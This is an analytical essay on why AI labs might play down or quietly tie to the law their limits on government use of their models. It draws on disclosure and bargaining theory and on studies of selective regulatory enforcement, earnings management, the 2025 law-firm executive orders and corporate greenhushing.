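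In *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, Suijs (1999) modeled a firm that faces both a fixed disclosure cost and an opponent who might act against it, and found that the combination rules out full disclosure. AI labs plausibly face both, since detailed policies take work to write and defend, and officials may react badly to them.

### Tougher demands after disclosure

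Information that a lab reveals now can also lead to tougher demands later. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied this problem in centrally planned economies. A planner who sees a factory do well sets it a higher target (the ratchet effect), so factories deliberately underproduce.

*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) models a firm that carries out two projects for a regulator. The regulator sees what the first project cost, but not how efficient the firm is or how hard its manager worked, and then sets terms for the second. If the firm has revealed exactly how efficient it is, those terms leave it only the minimum it needs to keep working for the regulator.

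The firm can avoid this by pretending to be slightly less efficient than it is. If it exaggerates its costs by a small amount d, it loses first-period profit roughly in proportion to d², but gains second-period profit in proportion to d. When d is small, the gain is much larger than the loss (if d is 0.01, d² is 0.0001). Laffont and Tirole proved that when efficiency can take any value in a range, no first-period contract will get every firm to reveal its efficiency.

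The regulator could in principle avoid the problem by promising not to use what it learns. Fiocco and Strausz (2014) attribute the ratchet problem to the regulator's inability to make that promise binding. Laffont and Tirole's simplest reason for assuming it cannot is that one administration cannot bind the next. An official who assures a lab that it can safely disclose its limits cannot make that assurance binding either.

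The ratchet could work in two directions for AI labs. If a lab shows that it can sustain stronger safeguards, a safety regulator may require them. If it relaxes a limit for one agency, it shows that the limit is negotiable, and the next agency may ask for the same. Labs therefore have a reason to say that their model cannot do something, even when they have chosen not to allow it.

Anthropic had accepted looser terms for the Department of War than for its commercial customers, and the department still pressed it to drop its two remaining limits. This fits the ratchet effect but is weak evidence for it, because the department wanted the "any lawful use" term from all its AI vendors, whatever they had conceded before.

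A buyer with many suppliers may have more reason not to exploit what one of them reveals. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) gives the example of Walmart, whose suppliers hide their true costs for fear of worse terms, and argues that the links between a large firm's many relationships can restore its ability to commit itself. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* makes the related argument that competition between firms can make regulators more effective. If other labs learn to hide information when the government exploits one lab's openness, the government might restrain itself, provided it cares more about what labs will tell it in future than about the concession it can get now.

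### A model of safety warnings

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, November 2026) applies disclosure theory to AI labs. The hostile audience in its model is a rival lab, not a state, so the results bear only indirectly on government penalties. Ding starts from Anthropic's April warning about the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", which shows how a competitor can read a warning as a claim of technical progress. Ding acknowledges that public records cannot establish whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

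In the model, Lab A first tests its system. It privately learns whether it has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, whether its research is advanced, and what a report would cost to prepare. If it has evidence, it chooses whether to publish a warning or keep quiet. Outside defenders respond to a warning by fixing the weakness it describes. Lab B, which sees only whether Lab A has issued a warning, then either keeps to its planned research schedule or speeds up.

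The warning proves that the danger exists. It does not directly reveal A's progress, but B can infer something about it because advanced labs find dangerous capabilities more often. In Ding's numerical example, 70% of labs with evidence of a danger are advanced, compared with 10% of labs without such evidence. B gains 10 from speeding up if A is advanced and nothing otherwise. B loses 3 by speeding up, plus another 3 from accident risk once a warning has confirmed the danger, so speeding up is then worthwhile only if A is at least 60% likely to be advanced.

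Advanced labs withhold more evidence because they have a lead to lose. When B speeds up, A loses 3 if it is advanced and 1 if it is not. Suppose a warning is worth 4 to A, minus the effort of preparing it, which could be anything from 0 to 12. If B always sped up after a warning, an advanced lab would issue one only when the effort was below 1, and other labs when it was below 3. Only 44% of warnings would then come from advanced labs, too few to make speeding up worthwhile for B. If B never sped up, the share would be 70%, enough to make speeding up worthwhile. In equilibrium, B speeds up after 61% of warnings.

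At that rate, when a report costs 3 to prepare, a lab that is not advanced publishes evidence that an advanced lab would withhold. The table shows what happens when a larger reward raises the value of a warning to 7, or when labs can also report confidentially to defenders.

| | Public warnings, worth 4 | Public warnings, worth 7 | Public warnings worth 4, plus a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
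| Advanced labs with evidence that report it | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other labs with evidence that report it | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that a public warning comes from an advanced lab | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance that B speeds up after a public warning | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

The larger reward produces more warnings, but B now speeds up after every one, and the risk of an accident rises. A modest reward can still help. In Ding's example, the best total value for a warning is about 2.5. The lab would get 0.75 of that without any reward, because it would suffer from an accident too. If labs get no reward, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk, since a lab would not spend resources preparing one unless the protection outweighed the danger from B's response. This can fail if B's faster research endangers people whose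 losses A does not bear.

The confidential channel reaches fewer defenders and gives only two-thirds of the protection, yet it reduces accident risk more than six times as much as public warnings alone. If B often sped up after public warnings, all advanced labs would report confidentially, and B would be speeding up to catch labs that had no lead. B therefore rarely speeds up, and both advanced and other labs report more. About a third of the advanced labs that report use the confidential channel.

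A lab with a strong independent limit resembles Ding's advanced lab, A, because it has the most to lose from a hostile audience and so the most reason to keep quiet. But Ding's audience, B, can only guess at A's progress, whereas a government customer can ask a lab about its limits or run into them. A government may also punish one lab to deter others, while B gains nothing by discouraging future warnings. A confidential channel protects A only because B cannot see it, so if a lab fears the government, its report would have to go to another body, such as an independent auditor.

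In Ding's results, the mix of labs behind public warnings is nearly the same in all three columns, although B's behaviour and the number of hidden findings differ greatly. A researcher who studied only published warnings would miss these differences. Ding recommends comparing the warnings with confidential logs that labs must keep for an oversight body. A similar comparison could help measure understatement by revealing limits that labs keep but do not publish.

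### Why a limit tied to the law does not bind the state

Silence does not help a lab if the state knows that a limit exists and objects to its independence. Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* how a negotiator gains power by giving up some freedom of choice. In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000 in total. A seller who knows about the bet can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

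The bet has a weakness: the seller can offer the third party a little money to release the buyer. If the buyer had made the bet with the seller, the seller could have waived it. A lab that promises the state only to obey the law is in a similar position, because the state can change the law. How easily it can do so depends on which part of the state the lab is dealing with. The Department of War can revise its own directives, but it needs Congress to change a statute. The department is therefore bound to some extent by a limit tied to a statute, but hardly at all by one tied to its own directive.

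A promise to obey the law still has value. Schelling observed that corporations benefit from the "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend to or sign a contract with a firm that could break its word freely. In the same way, the state can rely on a lab that has bound itself to obey the law, though the lab's promise does not restrain the state.

To restrain the state, a lab has to make its commitment to people the state cannot easily persuade to release it, such as its customers, its staff or the public. A public pledge makes it harder for the lab to back down, though Schelling noted that the other side may respond by trying to shut the public out. A quiet limit is also weaker because the lab can drop it without embarrassment, and a state that knows this will press harder.

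Vague wording can also loosen a commitment. Schelling advised that a negotiator who has to concede should find an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of the original commitment, and remarked that the other side may help by supplying one. A contract that puts a lab's red line next to a list of existing laws could give both parties such an excuse.

Besides the risk of losing a tool during an operation, the state has other good reasons to refuse a limit that only the supplier can lift. Elected officials answer to voters and courts for how they use force, and a private supplier does not. If a military system relied on several suppliers with different limits, commanders could do only what all of them allowed. A concession to one supplier would also encourage the others to seek their own, and Schelling described how a negotiator with many counterparts can refuse one by saying he would have to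 do the same for the rest.

A deterrent threat works only if the opponent believes the state will carry it out, and Schelling warned that visible loopholes make threats less credible. An adversary who knew that American military software might refuse certain orders could have less to fear.

One remedy is contractual. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports new federal procurement standards that require irrevocable government use rights, so a supplier cannot later withdraw permission. Another remedy is to make models easy to replace, because a veto matters less when the state can switch suppliers. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) includes this among its aims. Neither remedy is complete, because a right to use a model does not remove refusals the lab has trained into it, and switching does not help if every good supplier has the same limit.

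The objection is also weaker when a supplier states its limit before the sale and cannot interrupt an operation, since the state can then plan around the limit or buy elsewhere. A state could sometimes benefit from a limit it cannot lift. Schelling gave the example of American diplomats, who can hold a firmer position when Congress has fixed it by law. Similarly, a government's promise not to put its citizens under mass surveillance would be more believable if its suppliers refused to help with it, though the government would lose some flexibility.

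Self-binding can also end in deadlock. If both sides publicly commit to incompatible positions, they may fail to reach an agreement that both would have preferred. This may have happened to the Department of War and Anthropic in February 2026. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) judges that no major AI company had ever resisted a government more forcefully than Anthropic did. Schelling's analysis suggests that once both positions were public, each side would have found it harder to back down without damaging its reputation in later negotiations.

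### Choosing between silence and the law

An example with invented numbers shows how a lab might choose between giving up publicity and giving up independence. Public knowledge of a limit is worth 3 to the lab, in goodwill from customers and recruits. Independence is worth 4, because the lab wants to prevent certain uses even if the law allows them. An open independent limit is therefore worth 7, an open limit tied to the law 3, and no limit 0. A quiet independent limit, which the government customer knows about but the public does not, is worth 4.

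The government can impose a penalty of a for publicising an independent limit, and a penalty of b for having one at all. The open independent limit is then worth 7 − a − b, and the quiet one is worth 4 − b. The other two options incur neither penalty.

| Response | No penalty | a = 5, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 5 | Equal chance of either penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open independent limit | **7** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
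| Quiet independent limit | 4 | **4** | −1 | 1.5 |
| Open limit tied to the law | 3 | 3 | **3** | **3** |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A lab that expects to be punished for publicizing its limit stays quiet about it, while one that expects to be punished for setting a limit independently of the law ties its limit to the law. The public doesn't learn of the limit in the first case, and in the second it loses protection against uses that the law allows.

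The two penalties also interact. If publicity carries no penalty, the lab keeps its open independent limit until b exceeds 4. If the penalty on publicity has already silenced the lab, it gives up independence once b exceeds 1, because a quiet limit earns no goodwill to offset the penalty. A government that first discouraged labs from discussing their limits could later remove those limits more easily.

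Labs may not know which penalty they face, and courts have disagreed about what triggered Anthropic's. If both are equally likely, the lab ties its limit to the law, which is safe in either case. It would choose silence only if it were more than 80% sure that the government was punishing publicity. An unexplained penalty should therefore push labs more towards tying their limits to the law than towards silence.

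The government's penalty would be less effective if customers could recognise a limit that adds nothing to the law. The lab in the example gets 3 from such a limit because customers give it full credit. If they gave it credit worth only 1, a lab facing b = 5 would do better to keep its open independent limit, which is still worth 2.

Labs can also react differently to the same penalty because some care more about their limits than others. If a lab valued independence at 8 instead of 4, an open independent limit would be worth 11 − 5 = 6 to it when b = 5, and the lab would keep the limit. So when one lab holds out and another rewrites its limit, the government may have treated them differently, or it may have threatened both equally and only one gave in.

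A lab could also try to hide its limit from the buyer, for instance by signing an "any lawful use" contract while keeping a filter that blocks some lawful requests. It would then escape the penalty on independence unless the buyer found out. Suppose the buyer has a 30% chance of discovering the filter, and discovery would lower the lab's payoff by 12 through cancelled contracts, damages and lost trust. The hidden limit is then worth 4 − 0.3 × 12 = 0.4, which is barely better than having no limit and much worse than the 3 the lab gets from tying its limit to the law. Hiding the limit would be worth at least 3 only if the chance of discovery were one in twelve or lower.

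The real chance of discovery is probably higher than that. The Department of War tests models before it uses them, and a filter can be noticed whenever it blocks a request the contract allows. A lab could make discovery less likely by making the filter act less often, but the filter would then prevent fewer of the uses the lab wanted to stop. A hidden filter could also endanger people who rely on the model, because a commander cannot plan around an undisclosed refusal.

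## Studies of how firms respond to selective enforcement

The examples so far used invented numbers, so they cannot show how often governments treat similar firms differently or how much firms hide as a result. Researchers have measured both in older industries, but usually in separate studies. Researchers who document uneven enforcement seldom check whether firms then disclose less, and those who document concealment mostly study firms already dealing with an official rather than firms that have watched the state punish a rival.

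### Political connections and lighter penalties

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what listed companies tell investors. *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) examines whether long-term political connections, built through donations and lobbying, protect firms from SEC enforcement. Connected firms were less likely to face enforcement, and paid lower penalties when they did. Donations had more effect when they went to politicians who were well placed to pressure the SEC.

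The lighter enforcement that Correia found for connected firms may not reflect favoritism by the SEC. Firms choose their connections, and a company that can afford lobbyists can probably also afford lawyers who keep it out of trouble. Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, studied an earlier stage of oversight, the letters in which SEC staff question a company's reports. Connected firms were more likely to receive such a review, and their reviews covered more issues and involved more senior staff. If the letters lead firms to correct their mistakes early, they could explain some of the lighter enforcement.

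Heitz, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, used close congressional elections to approximate a random assignment of political connections. They studied races between 1980 and 2010 that the winner took by less than five percentage points. If a company donates to three candidates in such races, the number who win depends largely on luck, not on how the company runs its factories. Donors apparently could not predict the results, since the winners had received only about half of the contributions. The researchers then compared each company's Clean Air Act penalties in the year after an election with its penalties in other years.

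Across 4,805 company-years, a company's penalties were about 4.4% lower when the share of candidates it supported who won was 32 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) investigated politically connected firms as often as others. Air monitors within two miles of their plants showed no clear difference in pollution, except for weak evidence that connected firms emitted more carbon monoxide. A company's penalties rose again when a politician it had supported lost office. The reduction in penalties was larger for companies that had given a winning candidate the legal maximum of $10,000, and for those whose politicians sat on committees that oversee the EPA or its budget.

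The 4.4% figure is rough. The average company received 0.235 penalties a year, so more than three-quarters of company-years had none, and percentages calculated from logarithms are unreliable when so many values are zero. The monitors also pick up pollution from other sources, which could hide a real difference between the plants. Heitz and colleagues conclude that connections to Republicans helped and connections to Democrats did not, but their estimated effects on fines are almost the same for both parties, and only the Republican estimate passes even a lenient statistical test. They caution that the results may not hold for private companies or other kinds of environmental penalty.

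A regulator might be lenient with a donor without any politician asking it to. Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, argue that companies spend money on politics partly to show regulators that they are willing to fight. An agency with few inspectors would rather avoid a dispute with a company that will take it to Congress. In their model, large donors therefore comply less with the rules than small ones, yet the agency monitors them less. Data on inspections of 63 privately operated nuclear plants and on their parent companies' political spending strongly supported this. The model also predicts that companies with publicly visible problems cut their political spending, but the evidence for this was weaker. The sample covers one industry under one regulator, and the companies chose how much to spend.

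Enforcement can also vary with a firm's nationality. *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement* (Cohen and Li, 2020) found that US authorities became significantly more likely to act against foreign firms for bribery in the year before an election, but not against American ones. The study used the dates and places of congressional elections to separate this effect from other trends.

These studies support the premise that the state treats similar firms differently, but the best-identified difference is small, at 4.4% in Heitz and colleagues' study. They also measure leniency towards favoured firms more than punishment of disfavoured ones. They suggest that firms can respond by gaining political strength instead of concealing things. *Lobbying Against Enforcement*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, notes that earlier research on securities enforcement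 largely took the political environment as given, although firms try to change it. A lab with powerful allies might openly state a limit that a weaker lab would hide.

### Reporting lower profits to officials

Accounting researchers have looked more directly at what firms conceal. In the 1970s, Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman proposed that firms that fear taxes, regulation or public anger will choose accounting methods that make their profits look smaller. This became known as the political cost hypothesis. A very profitable oil company, for example, might want to report less profit while legislators are debating a special tax on oil.

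Accounting rules leave room for this because profit is not the same as cash. If a steelmaker decides that customers will never pay $1 million of what they owe, its reported profit falls by $1 million but its cash does not change. Such adjustments are called accruals. Most are legitimate, so a researcher who wants to detect manipulation has to estimate what a firm's accruals would normally have been.

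Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, devised a way to do so that accountants still call the Jones model. US firms could ask for protection from foreign competitors, and the International Trade Commission then investigated whether imports had injured the industry. Low profits helped to show injury. Jones took 23 firms from five industries that had sought relief and estimated the following equation for each, using data from earlier years:

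accruals / assets = a × (1 / assets) + b × (change in revenue / assets) + c × (plant and equipment / assets)

Assets are measured at the end of the previous year. The equation includes revenue because a firm with growing sales usually has more unpaid bills, and plant and equipment because they lose value every year. The difference between actual and predicted accruals is the part that managers may have chosen. If the equation predicts accruals of −3% of assets and the firm reports −6%, its managers may have reduced profit by 3% of assets. Jones found that accruals were unusually low in the year when the commission completed its investigation.

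But firms seek protection when business is bad, and bad business lowers accruals without any manipulation, for example when unsold stock loses value. The equation adjusts for falling revenue but not for every other effect of a slump. It can also miss manipulation, because managers have some influence over when they record revenue. With only 23 firms, a few unusual ones could substantially affect the results.

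*The Effect of Antitrust Investigations on Discretionary Accruals* avoids part of this problem. It covers 48 firms investigated for antitrust violations, which are more likely to have been accused of earning too much than too little. Their accruals were also lower during the investigation, while those of matched firms not under investigation stayed the same. This makes a slump a less likely explanation, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

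European evidence shows that this behaviour depends on how much a firm stands to gain. Godsell, Welker and Zhang (2017), in *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, studied EU firms that asked for tariffs on goods they said foreign rivals were selling too cheaply. These firms also reported lower profits around the start of the investigation. They did so more when accounting data directly affected the size of the tariff, and less when many firms had joined the petition. Every producer benefits from a tariff, so each can rely on the others to make the industry look injured.

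Firms that were raising money from investors also held back from understating their profits, because investors want to see high profits. The Smith School of Business' *Telling a Tale for a Tariff* explains that understatement was more pronounced in private firms, which have no share price to protect. This fits mutual discipline in Farrell and Gibbons's model, where the presence of a second audience discourages misleading the first. Applied to AI, it suggests that a lab with many customers who value its limits will play them down less than a lab that depends mainly on the government.

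Reporting lower profit resembles understating safety commitments. The steelmaker's accounts change while its cash stays the same, much as a lab's policy could become vaguer while its filter stays in place. Accounting researchers can detect the gap between profit and cash because auditors check both, but nobody audits a lab's filters in the same way. Godsell and colleagues also conclude that current methods can detect this kind of reporting where the incentive is clear. The incentive is less clear for labs, which do not know exactly what triggered Anthropic's punishment.

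An injured steel industry also needs officials to read its accounts because it is asking for a benefit, whereas a lab that wants to keep a limit would prefer officials not to notice it. The antitrust cases are closer to the labs' situation because those firms were trying to avoid harm, but they too were already under investigation. None of this research tests whether a firm changes its reports after seeing the state punish a competitor.

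### Reporting one's own violations

A firm that discovers it has broken an environmental rule has to decide whether to tell the regulator. A lab with a limit that officials would dislike is in a similar position, since it also knows something that could bring a penalty if it came out. In 1995 the EPA introduced its Audit Policy to encourage firms to report their own violations. As Stafford explains in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, the policy reduces or removes civil penalties for violations that a facility voluntarily discloses and corrects.

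Many states went further and passed laws to shield environmental self-audits, starting with Oregon in 1993. Some of these laws create a privilege, which lets a firm keep its audit reports out of court. This makes it safer for the firm to look for problems but gives it no particular reason to disclose them, and the EPA objected that the privilege would keep evidence secret. Other laws grant immunity from state penalties for violations that a firm reports and fixes, so the firm benefits only if it discloses them.

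*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) uses data on participation in the Audit Policy to study what makes firms report themselves. Facilities were more likely to self-report if they had recently faced enforcement measures, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The immunity result is the closest evidence in this literature that fear of punishment suppresses disclosure, because firms revealed more once the state removed the threat. But states did not adopt immunity laws at random. A state that passes one may be friendlier to industry in general, and firms there might have expected lenient treatment anyway.

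Enforcement could make firms more open because a facility that expects an inspector to find a violation loses little by reporting it first. The evidence conflicts, however, and research on companies' use of the policy found no sign that inspections and enforcement increased it. If the effect is real, a lab should be most candid with officials about limits they would discover anyway, such as a filter that blocks common requests, but it would still have little reason to tell the public.

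The violations that firms report under the Audit Policy tend to be relatively minor, and many concern paperwork. A firm might report a late form to look cooperative but not mention a leaking tank. Labs could similarly publish long accounts of uncontroversial safeguards while leaving out the limits that a powerful customer resents.

Toffel and Short (2011), however, found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that firms that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter enforcement they received seemed deserved. Regulators still had to monitor them. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes Short's research on facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, which suggests that monitoring firms does more than warning them to make such promises meaningful.

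The comparison with labs fails here because a polluter can disclose its violation, repair the problem and escape the fine, whereas a lab that discloses an independent limit to a government that objects to it can "correct" the matter only by giving up the limit. Immunity for disclosure would help the lab only if it also covered keeping the limit, and even then a buyer could choose another supplier. The ratchet effect also makes it doubtful that officials could keep a promise of immunity.

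### The 2025 orders against law firms

A more recent case resembles the labs' situation in several ways. On 6 March 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against Perkins Coie, a law firm that had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. The order suspended the security clearances of the firm's staff, restricted their access to federal buildings and required government contractors to disclose any business they did with the firm. Trump later issued similar orders against Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. The administration objected to the firms' past cases and lawyers, and accused the firms of discriminating in their diversity programmes. It argued that the president may decide whom to trust with secrets and public money.

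Paul Weiss settled within a week. It promised $40 million of pro bono work (free legal services) for causes that the administration also supported, and the president withdrew the order. By mid-April, eight other large firms had made deals, though none of those firms had been the target of an order. The nine firms promised a total of $940 million of pro bono work for causes such as helping veterans and combating antisemitism.

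The other four firms sued. Between 2 May and 27 June 2025, four federal district judges in Washington, two of them appointed by a Republican president, struck down all four orders as unconstitutional. The government appealed. By contrast, most of the firms that made concessions did so before the government had issued any such order against them.

This is strong evidence that punishing a few firms can change what others do. But the firms that sued and those that settled may have differed in more than courage. Firms that mostly handle mergers have clients who need approvals from federal agencies, and those clients may leave a firm that is in conflict with the government. A firm known for courtroom work could gain from showing that it fights. The split may therefore reflect how exposed each firm was to government pressure. If so, labs with different customers would probably also respond differently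 to the same threat.

The effect on the firms' work is harder to measure. The firms promised $940 million in future services, but that figure does not show what they would otherwise have done or which clients they turned away. Advocacy groups reported that large firms had become less willing to take cases against the administration, but a firm that declines a case usually leaves no public record. Researchers can compare how often large firms appear in court against the government with how often they did in earlier years, but this would miss lawyers who helped without putting their names on the documents.

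Some signs suggest that firms also became less visible. More than 500 firms signed a brief in support of Perkins Coie in April 2025, but most of the largest did not. Some may have agreed with the brief and kept quiet, and others may have had conflicts of interest or disagreed. Paul Weiss's settlement shows how two audiences can hear different things about one agreement. The president announced that the firm would not pursue diversity, equity and inclusion policies, but the version its chairman sent to staff reportedly did not mention them.

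### A few labs and one large buyer

The methods in these studies would mostly fail with AI labs because there are so few labs. Ten labs observed for five years would provide 50 observations, about a hundredth of what Heitz and colleagues had. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so it would be roughly ten times as large. If labs varied as much as polluting companies do, a difference in penalties would have to be around 35%, rather than 4.4%, to be as easy to detect. Excluding a supplier from government systems is a far larger penalty, so its effects may be visible without statistics. But a single dramatic event has many possible explanations, and no chance event like a close election determines which lab the state punishes.

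A buyer also has more discretion than a regulator, which makes uneven treatment harder to prove. The EPA is supposed to apply one law to every polluter, so lighter fines for donors are evidence of favouritism. A government buying software may legitimately prefer the supplier whose terms suit it, and two labs with similar limits can still differ in price, reliability or who interprets the contract. Even so, evidence from US federal contracting suggests favouritism. Large donors, especially donors to the president's party, are more likely to win contracts, and the pattern is strongest at agencies least protected from political pressure.

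Having few competitors could make concealment more attractive. The European firms that petitioned in large groups did less to depress their profits because the benefit went to everyone. A lab that plays down its limit keeps the whole benefit, since it is the one that avoids trouble. Free-riding is instead a problem for labs that want to resist. If one lab goes to court and wins, the others may gain the same freedom without having angered their customer, so each has a reason to let another go first.

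The law firms' settlements suggest that labs may also give in. The accounting studies are a poor guide where the customer would notice a hidden limit, so the settlements are more useful in those cases. Labs are more likely to understate their commitments where officials rely on what a lab writes, for instance when comparing published policies before choosing a supplier, or where the limit concerns a use that officials rarely attempt.

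Heitz and colleagues checked whether penalties rose again after a politician connected to a company lost office. A change of administration would allow a similar test of labs. If limits on government use reappeared in their policies soon afterwards, and records of earlier tests showed that the models had refused those uses all along, fear of the previous administration would plausibly explain why the labs had left them out. Limits that appeared in the policies and the models at the same time would more likely be new, or restored after the labs had dropped them.

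## Studies of firms that publicise less than they do

Some companies do more for the environment than they tell their customers or investors. Researchers call this greenhushing when it is deliberate, and it is the closest measured parallel to a lab keeping a safety commitment quiet. Researchers can sometimes use audits and fuel records to compare what a company said with what it did.

### What rural hotels told auditors and guests

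*Greenhushing* (Font, Elgammal and Lamond, 2016) studied 31 small accommodation businesses in the Peak District, a national park in England. Each had earned an environmental certificate by describing its practices in writing and letting an auditor visit. The descriptions contained 1,389 statements, of which only 407 (about 30%) also appeared on the businesses' websites.

The websites focused on what guests would enjoy, such as local food and walks from the front door. Only one mentioned climate change. One business said in an interview that it kept quiet about its carbon footprint because guests were paying a lot and it could not ask them to practise sustainability. Interviewees also thought that customers expect environmentally friendly cleaning products to clean less well.

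The 30% figure probably overstates how much the owners were hiding, and the interviews are better evidence of deliberate silence. An auditor wants to know that a cottage buys its cleaning materials in bulk, but few guests do, so leaving it off a holiday website is ordinary editing. The businesses were also unusually committed, since they had kept paying for the certificate after the park authority stopped subsidising it.

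Without the audits, even the count would mean little. Nieto-Garcia, Acuti and Khan (2025), in *‘Greenhushing’ is a trend that leaves businesses downplaying their environmental wins*, found that 62% of 300 UK hotel websites had no sustainability information. Some of those hotels may have been modest about their efforts, and others may have had nothing to report.

### Reported and actual emissions of electric utilities

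Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, compared the cuts in greenhouse gas emissions that 54 US electric utilities reported between 1995 and 2003 with the cuts they actually made, in tonnes. All the utilities had joined a voluntary government programme for reporting such cuts. The programme had few rules, so a utility could choose its own baseline and could report on single projects or on the whole company.

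The same utilities had to tell the federal energy regulator how much fuel they burned. A corporate officer certified those figures and faced penalties if they were false. No utility could yet capture its carbon economically, so Kim and Lyon were able to work out actual emissions from the fuel. Coal, for example, contains almost twice as much carbon as natural gas for the same amount of energy. They then calculated:

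gap = (reported cut − actual cut) / reported cut

If a utility reported a cut of 100,000 tonnes but achieved 80,000, the gap is 20%, and the utility exaggerated. If it achieved 130,000, the gap is −30%, and the utility understated its cut, which Kim and Lyon call brownwashing. The average gap was only 2.5%, and gaps near zero were the most common, but many utilities exaggerated and many others claimed less than they achieved.

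Growing utilities tended to exaggerate, because they needed permits for new and modified plants and a green reputation helps with regulators. Utilities in states that had deregulated electricity tended to under-report, especially when profits were low. Deregulation had ended the guaranteed return on their investments, so they had to worry more about shareholders, who might regard environmental spending as waste. Kim and Lyon cite studies in which share prices fell by about 1% after companies announced voluntary emissions cuts.

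Outside scrutiny reduced both distortions. In a state with average membership of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, growth increased exaggeration by about a third as much as it would have in a state with no members. Membership had a weaker effect on under-reporting.

The result for growth may have an innocent explanation. A growing utility burns more fuel, which shrinks its overall cut in emissions even if it honestly reports the cut from an individual project. Kim and Lyon controlled for changes in emissions and found no significant difference between utilities that reported projects and those that reported company totals. This makes the explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Their sample also leaves out the quietest companies. They had earlier found that utilities outside the programme reduced their emissions overall, while participants reported cuts as their emissions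 rose.

Lyon sums this up in the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*: "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely". The utilities under-reported to please investors, whereas a lab would do so to avoid trouble with the state. But a lab might similarly change its tone as its mix of customers changes.

### A panel of 1,512 companies

*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* looks for greenhushing among 1,512 large listed companies between 2003 and 2022. In standard disclosure models, the firms with the best news are the ones that publish. This study adds the possibility that outsiders examine a good company and wrongly conclude it is bad.

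In its model, companies have either strong or weak sustainability governance, meaning the ability to manage environmental and social risks. Outsiders cannot see which kind a company has, but they assume that one with more green initiatives is more likely to be strong. The more a company publicises, the more likely outsiders are to examine it. Strong companies pass the examination more often than weak ones, and outsiders revise their opinion of the company based on the result. Publicity also has a direct cost, which grows with the square of the amount of publicity. Weak companies copy whatever strong ones do, to avoid revealing that they are weak.

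Suppose strong companies pass an examination 80% of the time and weak ones 40%. If outsiders start out 30% sure that a company is strong, a pass raises that to 46% and a failure lowers it to 13%, so a strong company gains about 9 percentage points on average from being examined. If outsiders start out 10% sure, the average gain is about 5 points. If they start out 90% sure, a pass raises that only to 95% and a failure lowers it to 75%, and the average gain is less than 1 point. The best amount of publicity is proportional to the gain, so it rises and then falls as a company's reputation improves.

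The study attributes this silence to fear for reputation, but the silence in its model is closer to countersignalling. A strong company in the model always gains on average from scrutiny, and it goes quiet because it is already trusted and more publicity is no longer worth the expense. The model also contains no official who punishes good conduct, so it is of little use for predicting what a lab would do under political pressure.

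To test the model, the study scores each company from 0 to 1 on each of two lists of yes-or-no questions. The 24 questions about external actions include whether the company reported on efforts to reduce greenhouse gases and whether it endorsed standards such as the UN Global Compact. The 21 questions about internal actions include whether the company has a social responsibility committee and uses environmental criteria to choose suppliers. The study then divides companies into ten groups by their internal score and compares the groups' external scores a year later.

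| Group by internal actions | Extra external score | Extra external score, adjusted for the previous year's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least active) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.211 | 0.051 |
| 7 | 0.238 | 0.046 |
| 10 (most active) | 0.253 | 0.023 |

Both columns adjust for lasting differences between companies. In the middle column, the companies that did the most also publicised the most, as ordinary disclosure theory predicts. The fall appears only when the model also adjusts for the previous year's external score, and so compares companies that had been equally public a year earlier. A company that already took 22 of the 24 external actions could add only two more, so the fall may reflect the most active companies' limited room to increase their score rather than a wish to hide anything.

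The study also fits a curve to the data and reports that publicity peaks at an internal score of about 0.80. The peak moves to 0.72 after allowing for lasting differences between companies, and to 0.45 after also adjusting for the previous year. Only the last estimate would imply that greenhushing is common, because three-quarters of the observations have internal scores of 0.58 or less. A curve of this kind will eventually turn downwards if the data flatten out, even if the data never fall.

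Publicity appeared to peak at a lower internal score among companies free of public controversies (0.41) than among the others (0.54). But a second test, which put both groups into one equation with the same adjustments, gave a peak of 0.44 for both. A clean record may also mean that few people are watching the company, as larger companies tended to have worse scores.

A more basic problem is that the database draws largely on what companies publish. If a company kept an internal programme secret, the study would probably record that it had none. The panel can reveal companies that disclose a practice in one place and play it down elsewhere, but it will miss most that hide a practice completely.

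### The survey of 75 companies

Trellis' *Why 2025 was the Year of Greenhushing* (2025) reported a survey in which 85% of 75 companies had maintained or expanded their sustainability programmes, but only 16% had publicly reaffirmed them. The survey comes from Cooper and Hawkins' Harvard Business Review article, *Are Companies Actually Scaling Back Their Climate Commitments?* (2025). Cooper's *Action in the Backlash Era* (2026) explains that they tracked the companies' public policies, governance and communications from April 2024 to April 2025, rather than sending out a questionnaire.

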